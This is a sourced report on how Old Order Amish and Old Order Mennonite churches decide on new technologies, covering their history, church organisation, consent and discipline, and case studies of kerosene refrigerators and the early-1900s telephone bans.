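# How the Amish and Old Order Mennonites decide which technologies to accept, and whether the method could guide delegation to AI

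## Who the Old Order churches are and what the Ordnung is

The Old Order Amish and Old Order Mennonites are Christian churches, nearly all of them in the United States and Canada, whose members dress plainly, travel by horse and buggy and mostly speak a German dialect at home. Together they number a little under half a million people. Outsiders know them best for doing without cars, television and power from the public grid, but they do accept some technology. Each church considers new devices one at a time, weighs how a device would affect families and the congregation, and decides who may own it, who may use it and where. These decisions become part of the Ordnung (German for "order"), a mostly unwritten body of rules that members vow to keep. Some outsiders now propose this practice as a model for deciding which tasks to hand to AI. Whether it could work for that purpose depends a good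 deal on what kind of institution produces an Ordnung.

### From Zurich to the Old Order

Both churches descend from the Anabaptists, a radical wing of the Swiss Reformation. In January 1525 a few men in Zurich who disagreed with the city council over infant baptism baptised one another as adults. Infant baptism also entered children in the state's records, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*, so rejecting it separated church membership from citizenship. People now joined the church by choice, and the church stood apart from the society around it. In 1527 an Anabaptist conference at Schleitheim, north of Zurich, put these beliefs in writing, renounced violence, and made exclusion from fellowship the penalty for sin.

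Most Anabaptists came to be called Mennonites, after the Dutch preacher Menno Simons. In 1693 the Alsatian preacher Jakob Ammann broke with Mennonites he thought too worldly, partly because they no longer shunned, or avoided the company of, members they had expelled. His followers became the Amish. They began emigrating to Pennsylvania around 1717, and none remain in Europe.

The Old Order churches emerged in the nineteenth century. Between 1862 and 1878, Amish ministers held a series of meetings to reconcile congregations that wanted change with those that did not. When the meetings failed, the traditionalists withdrew, pledging to stay with the *alte Ordnung*, the old order of their forebears. Most of the progressive congregations eventually merged into the Mennonite Church. The Mennonites were dividing along similar lines. In *Mennonites in Canada, 1786-1920*, the historian Frank Epp traces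 departures in Indiana and Ohio (1872), Ontario (1889), Pennsylvania (1893) and Virginia (1900). In Pennsylvania, Bishop Jonas Martin led the traditionalists of Lancaster County out of the main Mennonite body, and this division is the most relevant to the rest of this report.

The Mennonite traditionalists objected to Sunday schools, revival meetings and preaching in English. Machines had little to do with the split. In Ontario, one immediate cause was a run of evening meetings in 1885 that produced thirty applications for baptism. Bishop Abraham Martin refused the applicants because of how they had come to the church, but a neighbouring bishop baptised them, and within four years the church had divided in two. *Old Order Mennonites*, by Third Way Cafe, lists the telephone among the disputed points, along with four-part singing and the height of the pulpit.

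Still, the reasoning seems similar to the later arguments about technology. According to Epp, the Old Order churches objected to Sunday school because it took the religious teaching of children away from the home. They worried about its effect on parents, and nobody claimed that teaching children on a Sunday was wrong. Epp also warns that the traditionalists rarely spelled out such arguments, so this account may make their reasoning more coherent than it was.

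### How many they are, and how the two churches differ

The Young Center, a research institute at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, counts the Amish every year. Its *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) reports 421,200 Amish adults and children in the United States and Canada in June 2026, up 32 per cent since 2017. Almost 60 per cent of them live in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. The total is sometimes given as 421,340, which includes the small communities in Mexico and Bolivia, as Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) explains.

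Few people expected this growth. In 1900 there were perhaps 6,000 Amish, according to the historian Steven Nolt (2015) in *Amish Stories, Images, and Identities*, and in the early 1950s professors at Yale urged a doctoral student to study them "before they died out". Converts add very little to the growth, which comes from large families and from the 85 per cent or more of children who join the church as adults.

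The Young Center's count includes only groups that drive horses and buggies, which leaves out the Beachy Amish, who broke away in 1927 and soon adopted cars. Amish America reports that several new factions have recently formed in Lancaster County and notes that any that adopted cars would drop out of the total. The figures therefore measure the growth of churches that kept the rule against cars and do not show how many congregations gave it up.

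There are far fewer Old Order Mennonites than Amish. The groups listed in the Young Center's *Old Order Mennonites (Horse-and-Buggy)* (2026), which draws on church directories from 2022 to 2025, total about 45,600 people. More than half belong to the Groffdale Conference, also known as the Wenger Mennonites, which traces its origin to Jonas Martin's movement of 1893. To a stranger its members look much like the Amish, and most speak the same dialect, but the two differ in ways that bear on technology. The Amish worship in one another's houses and have no organisation above the local congregation. Old Order Mennonites worship in meetinghouses, and most group their congregations into conferences. In 2018 part of the Groffdale Conference left to form a separate one, in a dispute over computers and over how much authority a conference should have.

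The Groffdale Mennonites also allow telephones and electricity at home and steel-wheeled tractors for farming, all of which most Amish churches refuse. But not all Mennonites are more permissive than the Amish. The Stauffer Mennonites, who separated in 1845, well before the other groups, allow none of these.

### The district and its ministers

Among the Amish, authority belongs to the church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households living within set boundaries such as roads and streams. Members take turns hosting the congregation in their homes every other Sunday, and a district that grows too large for this divides in two. North America had 3,285 districts in 2026. A settlement is a geographical cluster of districts, though more than half of all settlements have only one. The Young Center's *Twelve Largest Amish Settlements, 2026* (2026) lists 45,575 people in 301 districts for the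 Lancaster County settlement and 38,775 people in 332 districts for Holmes County, Ohio.

Districts with similar rules also form affiliations, which may span several states. Within an affiliation, ministers preach in one another's services and young people marry across district lines. The Young Center's *Organization* page counts more than forty affiliations. Amish America's *What are Amish "Affiliations"?* says there were three or four at the start of the twentieth century. The current count is uncertain because scholars disagree about what an affiliation is, and *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations?* (Petrovich, 2017) calls them "notoriously difficult to chart".

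No headquarters, synod or national conference has authority over the districts. A committee formed in the 1960s represents many of them to the federal government, at first about the military draft, but it does not write their rules. Neighbouring churches keep their rules roughly similar because they want to remain in fellowship. A district whose rules differ too much from its neighbours' risks losing access to their preachers and marriage partners.

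Each district has a bishop, two or three ministers and a deacon. The bishop baptises, marries, ordains and presides over members' meetings; the ministers preach; the deacon looks after members in need. All are men, and they serve without a salary or formal theological training, normally for life. The Young Center's *Leadership* page describes how a district fills a vacancy. Men and women nominate candidates, and every man with enough nominations (often three) enters "the lot". Someone puts a slip of paper with a Bible verse in a hymnbook and mixes it with others, so that there is one book for each candidate. Each man picks a book, and the one who finds the paper takes office. Members believe that God has chosen him.

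The procedure prevents campaigning, and a man can hardly prepare for the post or decline it. Amish America's *How Do Amish Youth Prepare For Baptism?* notes that young men are told before baptism that taking the vow means they may be called to serve later in life. So the people who guide a district's decisions about telephones or solar panels are farmers, carpenters and shop owners who must follow those decisions themselves.

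### The vow and the rules

Children who grow up in an Amish community become church members only if they ask for baptism, usually between 18 and 22. Candidates spend several weeks in instruction, during which the bishop goes over the Ordnung with them, and then promise before God and the congregation to uphold it for life. According to the Young Center's *Religious Rituals* page, a person who leaves before baptism faces no formal penalty, but one who makes the vow and then abandons it faces excommunication and shunning. The rules therefore do not formally bind unbaptised teenagers, who in some settlements own things their parents may not.

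The Ordnung covers much more than technology. According to the summary on the Young Center's *Regulations* page, Old Order Amish churches forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, draw electricity from public lines, attend high school or college, join the military or file for divorce. The rules also require a certain style of hat, beards for married men and head coverings for women. Members learn most of the rules through practice and word of mouth, and reaffirm the Ordnung twice a year before communion. When a new question comes up, the congregation discusses it until members settle on a view. The answer is then "grafted into the Ordnung", as the communication scholar Diane Zimmerman Umble puts it in *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003).

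Members acknowledge that some rules have no direct support in scripture. They defend these rules on the ground that breaking them would be worldly and would disrupt the community, and they often explain a rule by saying "That's just our way." They also don't believe that plain clothes save anyone. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, they regard their dress as Amish clothing, not as Christian clothing. Another church can therefore reach a different answer without either being in error.

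The Amish therefore have no single rulebook, and a claim about what "the Amish" allow usually applies to only one settlement. The Young Center's *Diversity* page gives several examples. Women in one affiliation may use only foot-powered sewing machines, while women in another run theirs on batteries. Some regions permit power mowers and others do not. Most groups light their buggies with batteries, but the strictest use kerosene lanterns. A bishop of the Swartzentruber Amish, one of the most conservative affiliations, has said that the Lancaster Amish differ from his own people as much as the "English" (anyone who is not Amish) do.

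### Why a machine can be harmless and still be refused

The rules are meant to protect an attitude called *Gelassenheit*, roughly "yieldedness". Umble defines it as submission to God, the church, its ministers, one's parents and tradition; in daily life, a person gives in to others for the sake of the community. The Young Center's *Communal Values* page calls it the opposite of "bold individualism". It is also hierarchical, since members are to obey their leaders and wives their husbands. The Amish argue that limits bring belonging and security, which they value more than the choices they give up.

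A second principle is separation from the world. The Amish take literally the biblical description of God's people as "strangers and pilgrims", and expect to remain a minority that lives visibly apart. The third principle is that a church is its people. The Amish dialect word for church, *Gmay*, refers to the people and comes from the German for community. The Amish see faith less as a set of doctrines than as a shared way of life, which people can keep up only if they live near one another and meet often.

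Together, these beliefs lead to particular worries about technology. If the Christian life means depending on others, a device that lets a person manage alone is a spiritual problem, however useful it may be. In Nolt's view, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), Amish churches see this power to make people self-reliant as technology's chief danger. If the church must stay separate, broadcasting is a threat because it brings outside values into the home. If the church exists through face-to-face contact, cars will weaken it by scattering its members.

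None of this requires a belief that machines are evil. Nolt quotes an Amish handbook that calls the use of a car "hardly wrong in itself"; the objection is to where its free use would lead. The churches do not reject an invention because it is new or accept it because it saves labour. The best evidence that they do not consider machines evil is that the same district will judge the same tool differently depending on where it is used. Rules are strictest in schools, then in homes, looser in barns and shops, and loosest on distant building sites, where a contractor may be allowed to use power tools.

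Social effects do not explain every rule, though. Nolt mentions a few things that nearly all Amish churches forbid, including television and air travel, and suggests that some of them are unacceptable because they symbolize modern life too clearly. Other rules, especially those on dress, largely serve to show who belongs.

The Amish have kept accepting new technology rather than stopping at some chosen year. Recent additions in many churches include gas grills, LED buggy lights and battery-powered hand tools, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*. A passage reposted as MAP Ministry's *The Amish understand a life-changing truth about technology* (2018) places their ideal "in the past, circa 1850", but also says that no rule bars them from new inventions. The Old Order Amish church did not exist in 1850, and an Amish farm would have looked much like its neighbours. The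 reference site Peaceful Societies says that many rural Amish used technology comparable to that of other country people until about a century ago. The gap opened when other people bought cars and connected to the grid and the Amish did not.

### From the farm to the shop

Until the 1960s most Amish families lived by farming. In the large settlements most no longer do, and in some communities fewer than one household in ten now gets its main income from farming. The Young Center's *Occupations* page calls the move into other work the biggest change in Amish society in the last century.

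The move away from farming began earlier in some places than in others. Around Goshen, Indiana, men took factory jobs as early as the 1940s. According to figures Nolt gave the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review, a slight majority of Amish households there relied on farming in 1980, but only about a third did by 1990. *Occupational Differentiation and Change in an Ohio Amish Settlement* (1984) used church directories to find that 31 per cent of 891 household heads in the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, farmed in 1982. The population was growing fast while land was scarce and expensive, and small farms had to compete with mechanised ones.

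Most Amish businesses are family-run, with fewer than ten workers, and make furniture, sheds and other wood products, though the larger ones can sell more than $5 million in goods a year. Construction crews travel long distances to build for non-Amish customers. In northern Indiana, many Amish men assemble recreational vehicles in factories owned by non-Amish people.

The change altered which technologies church members wanted. A dairy farmer working at home with his children could easily do without a telephone, but a cabinetmaker with customers in another state, or a builder whose crew is fifty miles away, loses orders without one. Nolt reports that during and after the 2009 recession, a growing number of Amish business owners told their churches that phones were becoming essential to their livelihoods.

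## How a church decides on a new technology

An Amish church district considers business owners' requests for a telephone in the same meetings that deal with hats, quarrels between neighbours and readiness for communion. It uses the same procedure for machines as for other matters, and members often skip the early steps.

### From the first user to the members' meeting

By the time a church considers a new technology, somebody is usually already using it. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, gave Quartz the example in 2018 of a man who gets fed up with axes and starts using a chainsaw. No rule covers chainsaws, so he hasn't broken any, though his neighbours may give him stern looks. Other members ask first, and the bishop may let them use the device if they agree to give it up should the church later refuse it.

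People then talk about the device and watch its effects. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, church leaders may allow a device for the time being without ruling on it, or wait to see what it does in another district. The same page describes the bishop's main power as control of the agenda. He does not impose rules on his own, but he decides which questions come before the members and can refuse to take one up. If enough members feel strongly, he comes under pressure to change his mind.

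The bishop also confers with his ministers and deacon, and in some settlements the bishops of many districts meet regularly. Wider meetings do not always produce agreement. In September 1955, according to an account by Bishop Joseph Peachey, church leaders in Holmes and Wayne Counties, Ohio, called ministers together to make peace. The main dispute concerned some laymen who had left their congregation because they would not take part in a shunning its leaders had ordered. The assembly completed a split between the Old Order churches and the group now known as the Andy Weaver Amish.

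Controversial questions go to a members' meeting. The Young Center's examples include cell phones, computers, fancy furniture and immodest dress, and it says disagreements over details sometimes become contentious. One minister said that members try to find out how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church" (Wetmore 2007, summarised by Peaceful Societies). The decision depends on what a district most wants to keep. The anthropologist Karen Johnson-Weiner notes that some groups have kept innovations to a minimum to preserve family farms and shared labour, while others have allowed more as their economies changed (described by Goshen College, 2016).

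The church can also accept a device with conditions. In the 1960s and 1970s, new safety regulations required American dairy farmers to agitate and chill their milk and ship it every day. Wetmore told Quartz that some Amish communities stopped selling milk and made cheese instead. Others installed propane refrigeration, which kept their farms off the public grid. But they would not work on Sundays, so they arranged for local wholesalers to collect the milk early on Saturday and again on Saturday night.

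### Whether the community "votes"

Each district reviews its Ordnung twice a year at a council meeting, two weeks before communion. Rebecca Miller's *What Happens At An Amish Communion Service?* describes how this works in her part of the Holmes County settlement. The ministers meet beforehand to decide what changes to propose and to make sure they agree. At the council meeting, after several hours of preaching, the bishop goes over the rules and tells the members that the ministers agree and would like to hold communion in two weeks. The ministers then ask each person for their *Rot*, which Miller translates as "vote/council". If everyone is in unity, communion goes ahead. On the Sunday in between, members fast, pray and try to let go of grudges.

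The reply is close to a set speech. According to a comment under Amish America's *Council Meeting in the Amish Church* by the father of a convert in Belle Center, Ohio, members whisper it into a minister's ear. His son says that he agrees with the Ordnung, wants to share communion with the whole church, would like help with his weaknesses and wants to know if he has offended anyone. The son did not know before his first council meeting that he would need such a speech, and a seventeen-year-old workmate wrote one out for him phonetically.

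"Consent" describes how an Amish church decides on a new technology better than "vote" does. The ministers first agree on a position, then ask every member, women included, to join them in it. A bare majority does not settle the matter, and a district with unresolved problems may be unable to hold communion or ordain a minister. Men and women cast secret votes when they nominate ministers, as Amish America's *Amish Church (How It Works)* explains, but a member who objects to the Ordnung has to tell a minister directly. Popular accounts often call the decision a vote. Josiah Neufeld writes in *How to Navigate New Tech Like the Amish* that "the community votes on whether to accept it", Quartz uses the same word, and even Amish America refers to issues that members vote on.

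It is harder to tell how freely members consent. One reader replied to Miller that an acquaintance had attended Old Order council meetings for fifteen years and never heard anyone disagree. The convert in Belle Center said members can speak to the ministers privately, raise the problem at a members' meeting, or mention a concern when they give their assent. In a severe dispute, the ministers may bring in colleagues from another community, who interview every member and recommend a solution. Miller said her own church worked in much the same way.

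These are second-hand remarks from a comment thread, but they are compatible. The council meeting will be quiet whether members have raised their objections in private beforehand or are afraid to object, and a visitor could not tell the difference.

### What happens to a member who refuses

Enforcement begins when the ministers visit the member and ask him to "put away" the forbidden device. If he keeps it, the bishop may excommunicate him, and the other members then shun him. He can return at any time by confessing before the bishop or the church, which usually reinstates him after about six weeks. Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline* calls this possibility of return "an open back door". Wetmore omitted it when he told Quartz that nobody in the community may ever speak to such a person again.

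A man who had been excommunicated twice told Amish America that churches shun people "with great reluctance", when nothing else has worked. Shunning can still be devastating for the person shunned.

Discipline can be slow. Amish America mentions one church that was about to deal with a member at its council meeting after problems had built up over a long time. Such problems, which may include using forbidden technology or attending another church, can delay communion for the whole district if they remain unresolved at the council meeting. A man who will not give up a device can therefore delay communion for his relatives and neighbours, which probably persuades some people to comply before anyone mentions excommunication.

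Districts put similar pressure on one another. According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, bishops barred four districts from communion in 1964 for not applying the larger group's standards on technology. In February 1966 thirty families, under threat of excommunication, held a separate service. By the autumn of 1967 their group had three districts in Lancaster County and about a hundred families, and it became part of the New Order Amish.

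### Experiment or gradual bargaining

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote the best-known description of the process in *Amish Hackers* (2009), a post on his blog The Technium, and returned to the subject in chapter 11 of *What Technology Wants* (2010). His typical innovator is "Ivan", an "Amish alpha-geek" who wants to try every new gadget. Ivan asks his bishop whether he can try one, and the bishop tells him to go ahead but to be ready to give it up. His family, neighbours and bishops then watch how the gadget affects him and the people around him, and the bishops can reject it even years later.

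Kelly's best evidence is the case of credit cards. A few Amish people got them, presumably for business at first. The bishops noticed that cardholders were overspending and falling into debt, and that their families had to help them recover. After this trial, the elders ruled against the cards. Kelly also heard that the first people to ask for mobile phones were two ministers who worked as building contractors. The bishops suggested keeping the phones in their hired drivers' vans, and the community watched how that went. Ed Tenner (2005), in *Plain Technology*, similarly writes that each bishop allows experimentation before deciding.

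According to Wetmore, the Amish watch what a technology does to other Americans before they decide on it. "The Amish use us as an experiment," he told Quartz. He once asked an Amish man why his people did without cars. "Look what they did to your society," the man said, and asked whether Wetmore knew his neighbours' names, which he did not.

That is a good reason for keeping the rule against cars, but it can hardly be how the rule began. Kelly notes that Old Order churches refused cars when they were new, before anyone could have seen most of their effects on American neighbourhoods. The man was defending a decision that earlier generations had made with much less evidence. Ivan's story has a different weakness as evidence, because he is a composite character and Kelly wrote the bishop's lines. Kelly also says that the Amish begin by refusing new things, whereas Wetmore says that nothing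 is off limits until the church has discussed it. The man with the chainsaw may show how both could be right, since his neighbours give him stern looks even though he has broken no rule.

Ethnographers describe a less orderly process. For *Amish Workarounds* (2014), the communication scholar Lindsay Ems interviewed five men in a large northern Indiana settlement in 2011 and 2012. All five owned businesses and were ministers, deacons or bishops. She found that rulings on a device often followed "a period of improvisation", in which people worked out their own ways of using it.

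One of the five, whom Ems calls Amos, owned a large shop with several Amish partners. They discovered that they had been underpricing their goods and had lost $200,000. Amos was unsure how his partners would react when he suggested a computerised sales and stock system, but they were relieved. They had someone install it on a computer that could not connect to the internet. Amos and his partners were unsure whether this was right religiously, but Ems mentions no request to a bishop or agreed trial. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, whom she quotes, calls such arrangements "bargains struck" by people who want to keep their traditions and make a living.

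The two accounts imply different degrees of church control. In Kelly's version, the bishop sets his conditions before anyone depends on the device. In Amos's case, any ruling would have come after the shop had reorganised its work around the computer, when a refusal would be far more disruptive. The credit card decision shows that a church can still take something away at that stage. Wetmore's chainsaw case is closer to Amos's computer than to Ivan's gadget because the man starts using the saw without asking anyone, although Wetmore offers it as an example of careful choice.

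### Guidance that never enters the Ordnung

Much of what governs a device never becomes a formal rule. Ems spent three years in total on fieldwork and interviewed about thirty influential Amish people. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, she describes three informal mechanisms that work alongside the formal rules.

The first is teaching people the proper use of a technology, for which bishops, ministers and deacons are mainly responsible. They hold, and sometimes provoke, conversations with members, partly to learn what people think and partly to move opinion in one direction. Ems suggests that leaders often have more influence here than in formal proceedings. A businessman named Sam told her that adolescents in particular need to learn "the why" of the restrictions.

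Members also rely on old arrangements when they consider something new. Leon, a bishop in Ems's earlier study, said his church had recently begun to allow photographs on identity documents, although he still thought it wrong to hang family photographs at home. He needed a passport to work in Canada, and his church could treat it as a "tool for work", the category that already covered the diesel generator behind his furniture shop. Similar reasoning applied to the contractors' phones that Kelly describes. Amish neighbours already shared telephones in small sheds outside their homes, and a van with a phone in it could count as another shed.

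The third mechanism is to treat proper use of technology as a mark of being Amish. Amos paid non-Amish people to do things for him that he felt he should not do himself. He compared this to wearing plain dress, which made it harder for him to go to places where he did not belong. Having to go through someone else likewise made it harder to misuse a computer. Ems argues that once a church approves such an arrangement and it spreads, it becomes a recognised sign of membership in that community.

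Informal guidance leaves members room to decide for themselves. Ems repeatedly met members who owned mobile phones even though their churches had rules against them. The leaders she interviewed persuaded her that this was legitimate adaptation, not the exploitation of a loophole. They may be right, but they were not neutral. One of her closest contacts, a minister she calls Noah, had a smartphone and a Facebook account.

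### The kerosene refrigerators of northern Indiana

In the 1980s a settlement in northern Indiana argued over whether to allow kerosene refrigerators. Ems summarises Dachang Cong's study of the dispute, *Amish Factionalism and Technological Change* (*Ethnology*, 1992). Members generally favoured the refrigerators, but some church leaders opposed them. In the conflict that followed, one conservative bishop lost his position. A small group left for southern Michigan to live under stricter rules, and many of the churches that remained accepted the refrigerators.

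Cong concluded that accepting refrigerators helped keep most of the community together. Members could have one without giving up what he called the "key features" of Amish life: worship at home, buggies instead of cars, no electricity, horses in the fields and plain clothes in solid colours. Most of these features are visible to anyone passing an Amish farm, unlike a refrigerator, which only visitors to the house see.

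This does not look much like a trial. Other Americans had owned refrigerators for decades, so the settlement had plenty of experience to draw on, but Ems's summary does not describe members weighing what refrigerators had done to other families, or anyone like Ivan trying one out while his neighbours watched. The argument Cong records is about which practices made people Amish. Most members found a device acceptable if it left those practices unchanged, whatever else it might do.

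The dispute also shows the limits of a bishop's control over the agenda. Amish bishops normally serve for life, yet this one could not hold out against a congregation that wanted the refrigerators. Part of the minority moved away unpersuaded, and the people who remained could then agree. Cong's claim that the decision preserved the community is plausible for the majority, but it is hard to test because nobody knows how many families would have left if the churches had refused.

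### Who has less say

Women give their assent at the council meeting, but they have no place in the earlier meeting where the ministers agree on what to propose, because only men hold office. The convert in Belle Center said that special members' meetings called over a problem are usually for heads of households, which presumably means mostly men. The five people Ems interviewed for her first study were all men who held church office. Her summary of the refrigerator dispute mentions leaders and members but not what women wanted, although the refrigerators were going into their kitchens.

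Family ties can make disagreement hard for women in particular. Knowledge (XXG) describes a hypothetical woman whose daughter has married into another district. If a change in the rules led to a break with that district, she might never speak to her daughter again, so she might not support the change even if she wanted it.

Unbaptised people have no formal say. At council meetings in Lancaster County and elsewhere, they must leave before the review of the Ordnung begins. This excludes teenagers who may have more experience of a new device than anyone who stays. They can later refuse to join the church without being shunned, but by then they will have grown up under rules that other people chose.

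Business owners seem to be in a stronger position, especially when they are also ministers. The contractors who asked for mobile phones and the shop owners who needed a computer belonged to the small group of men who advise the church on technology. They can explain exactly what a refusal would cost them, but the harm to a congregation when its members talk to one another a little less is much harder to measure.

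Members who dislike the outcome can move. *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology* reports the economist David Friedman's argument that this is what restrains Amish leaders. Decisions are consensual in form, but most people follow the bishop, which makes him something like a dictator whose subjects are free to leave. The refrigerator dispute suggests that members can also resist without leaving, but some do move over technology. One of Ems's informants knew of families who had left northern Indiana for smaller, more remote settlements where they could live more "restrained" lives. In *Our faith will be lost if we adopt technology*, Ian Birrell (2018) describes meeting Daniel Weaver, who had sold a successful clothing business in Ohio and moved to New York because he feared the rules on technology were becoming too lax.

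All of these people moved to stricter churches, as did the group that went to Michigan. The Lancaster County families who broke away in the 1960s because they wanted looser standards did so under threat of excommunication. This limited evidence suggests that being able to leave protects members who want less technology better than it protects those who want more.

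## The telephone: banned from the house, allowed at the end of the lane

By 1900 an Amish or Old Order Mennonite farmer in Lancaster County could get a telephone about as easily as anyone else in the countryside. Bell had served the city of Lancaster since 1879 but concentrated on towns. After its key patents expired in 1893, rival companies competed for rural customers. Some farmers built their own lines by stringing wire between fence posts or using the middle strand of a barbed-wire fence. Four to six neighbours shared such a party line, and any of them could pick up a receiver and hear the others' calls. Umble, whose research is the main source for this history, found that company lines had reached the Old Order Mennonite villages by 1899 and the Amish settlement by 1900.

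Plain people, as the Amish, Old Order Mennonites and related churches are known, helped to build this network. Most of the people who organised the Conestoga Telephone and Telegraph Company in 1902 belonged to a congregation of Amish Mennonites, the more progressive side of the nineteenth-century Amish division. The Enterprise company, founded the same year, had several Mennonites and one Old Order Mennonite on its board. Some Old Order members were already using the telephone when their churches began to argue about it.

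### Why Bishop Martin gave way

Jonas Martin, who had led the division of 1893, preached against owning telephones. Other leaders disliked telephones less, or thought them not worth splitting the church over. By 1906, according to Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, Old Order Mennonites from Ontario to Virginia had telephones at home and shares in telephone companies. Martin wrote to many of these communities, and his surviving letters make the Mennonite dispute much better documented than the Amish one.

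In August 1905 Martin ruled that members should not own telephone shares, but he did not tell anyone to give up a telephone. Shares may have been easier to forbid, because Plain churches already objected to business partnerships with outsiders. Epp notes that the Amish ministers' meetings of the 1860s and 1870s had disapproved of owning bank stock.

Two years later Martin made a formal concession, after the oldest and most conservative deacon in his district pleaded with him to avoid a split. The ruling let lay members, but not ministers, have telephones: "they that want to telephone can go and telephone and pay for it".

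In Indiana the same argument split the Old Order Mennonite church. John Weaver, an elderly preacher who had helped to found it, wrote to Bishop John Martin that discord was "much more grievous in the sight of the Lord than the phone" (quoted in Hoover, *A Letter Defining Old Order Mennonite Worship in the Nineteenth Century*). The bishop was not persuaded, and on 17 May 1907 he walked out of the church's conference, followed by ten ministers and four deacons. According to Isaac Horst's *The Markham Waterloo*, a history of a later Mennonite division, this gave him two-thirds of the ministry but only a third of the members, a ratio Horst considers typical of divisions over modern things. If Lancaster's ministers were similarly conservative, Jonas Martin's compromise placed its one restriction on the ministers, who minded it least.

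The Ontario church had settled the question earlier and differently. Peter Shirk, a miller, had a telephone in his mill as early as 1883. When the Old Order group separated in 1889, it let him keep that telephone but banned telephones in homes. Horst reports that the rule was still in force a century later.

These churches shared a faith and corresponded with one another but reached three different results. Horst's explanation is that Indiana's first division was thirty-five years past, long enough for opinions to drift apart again, while Lancaster had divided only fourteen years earlier. Temperament may have mattered as much, since both Bishop Martins opposed the telephone but only one was willing to back down.

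Jonas Martin's concession had an unforeseen use in 2020, when the pandemic stopped in-person worship in the Groffdale Conference for the first time in more than a century. Members used their landline telephones instead, according to WSLS's *Some Old Order Mennonites feel called to return to church*.

### The quarrel on the party line

The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County kept few records of their dispute over telephones. One account comes from an unnamed Old Order man quoted in Invention & Technology. He wrote that some Amish families had put in telephones, and two women were talking on the line about a third, who had taken down her own receiver and heard them. It "made quite a stink", and the quarrel came before the church. The bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, "we would better not have them". Some members gave theirs up, others refused,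 and a group broke away.

The date of the ban is uncertain. Umble places the height of the argument in 1909 and 1910. Woodslane, a distributor of her book *Holding the Line*, says the Amish had banned telephones from their homes by 1909. Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, which follows Kraybill, dates the rule to 1910. The Old Order man remembered the lines going up in about 1910, ten years later than Umble found, so his account is better evidence for the quarrel than for its timing. The group that left held its first separate service in September 1909 and ordained its own ministers the following February. A decision reached over several months would fit both dates given for the ban.

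About 35 families left, roughly a fifth of the membership. They went by several names, so the sources seem to conflict more than they do. The Old Order man calls them the King church, after an early bishop, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project calls them the Peachey church, after a preacher. Invention & Technology says they became the Beachy Amish, but that name comes from the 1927 division in another Pennsylvania county, and the Lancaster group didn't join the Beachy churches until 1950.

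People disagree more seriously about why they left. Old Order Amish people remember the telephone as a principal cause, though even the Old Order man calls it "one of the issues but I suppose there were some more". The Beachy Amish say the main issue was shunning, particularly whether a church should shun people who had left it to join another. Umble takes a middle view, that the telephone helped to mark existing disagreements, including one about excommunication, but did not create them by itself.

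Umble's reading seems the most convincing. For years the families who left lived much as the Old Order did and took up telephones and electricity only gradually, which would be odd if they had left mainly to keep their telephones. Their later history may also have affected how the Old Order remembered the split. They eventually accepted cars and tractors too, and the Old Order Amish came to see them as an example of what happens when a church lets worldliness in.

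The disputes over the telephone and shunning were probably hard to separate at the time. Nearby Amish Mennonites ran a telephone company, so an Amish man who wanted to keep his telephone could join their church. How much he would lose by joining depended on whether his relatives and old neighbours then had to shun him.

### What the churches were afraid of

Telephone companies and Old Order leaders largely agreed about what a telephone did. A Bell advertisement said, "The old order of things has passed." Another advertisement said a telephone would widen readers' circle of "desirable acquaintances" and give them "a social distinction in the country", and a third recommended making a "telephone visit" to relatives and friends. A newspaper in the county praised the telephone as a "sitting room for the community" that spared families the trouble of travelling.

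These were reasons for the Old Order churches to be wary. Umble explains that their members communicated mainly through worship, silence, shared work and visiting, all of them based in the home. Even when they dealt with outsiders, their dress and dialect reminded them where they belonged. People talking by telephone can't see each other's plain clothes, and they aren't together at a kitchen table with children listening. Amish America, citing Umble's book, adds that visits helped maintain the community's standards. A family that telephoned instead of driving over would save an afternoon, but the church would lose the benefit of the visit.

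Amish leaders objected that the telephone was unnecessary, brought members into contact with outsiders, encouraged pride and individualism, and tempted women to gossip. An anti-telephone tract that circulated in the area conceded that the device was "handy in many ways for people to know everything quickly", but objected that such knowledge was worldly, which made the telephone "a sinful network".

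People outside the Amish community also complained about gossip on the telephone. In the summer of 1906, the newspaper in New Holland printed a series of articles and letters about people who listened in on party lines, courted over them or used foul language. In response, telephone directories included rules for proper use. The Amish had the same problem with the same equipment, but their leaders removed the telephone from the house instead of relying on people to use it better.

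They were also men ruling on a quarrel between women. The explanation had changed little thirty years later, in 1940, when an Amish man complained that telephones led women to waste time talking about clothes and parties, according to Walter Kollmorgen (1942), in *The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture. Kollmorgen regarded this as a rationalisation and thought the ban's practical value was that it kept members at some distance from outsiders. Whichever reason mattered more, a woman who worked at home all day probably lost more from the ban than her husband did, and the later exceptions mostly served businesses.

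### A ruling on harm already seen

Epp writes that the Old Order churches did not foresee that the telephone would one day be "man's master as much as his servant", but that perhaps they felt it.

The Lancaster evidence suggests that the Amish ban had a more ordinary cause, a quarrel. Telephone lines had run through the Amish settlement for nearly ten years before the ban, and some families had used them. According to the Old Order man's account, the Amish banned telephones because a woman overheard her neighbours and the congregation had to deal with the result. Fears about worldliness had circulated well before that, and Jonas Martin preached on them, but they did not lead either church to take telephones out of its members' homes. The Mennonites never required lay members to give up their telephones.

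The leaders could rule this way because the harm appeared within a few years, it happened inside the congregation, and everyone could see which use of the telephone had caused it. Telephones were also easy to remove. But by the time of the ruling some members were attached to theirs, and the leaders had to enforce the rule during a division.

Experience did not settle what the rule should be, either. Old Order Mennonites in the same county had the same party lines and presumably the same eavesdroppers, but they kept the telephone because Martin judged a split to be the greater harm. The Amish leaders held to their rule and lost a fifth of their members.

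### Outhouses, quarries and other people's telephones

The Amish banned having a telephone at home but never banned using one, and for decades Amish people in Lancaster County used telephones that belonged to someone else. When Kollmorgen lived among them for four months in 1940, the settlement had many public telephone stations, which church members were free to use. They also asked to use their neighbours' telephones. Some neighbours resented this and told Kollmorgen that a church which condemned the telephone ought to be consistent and do without it.

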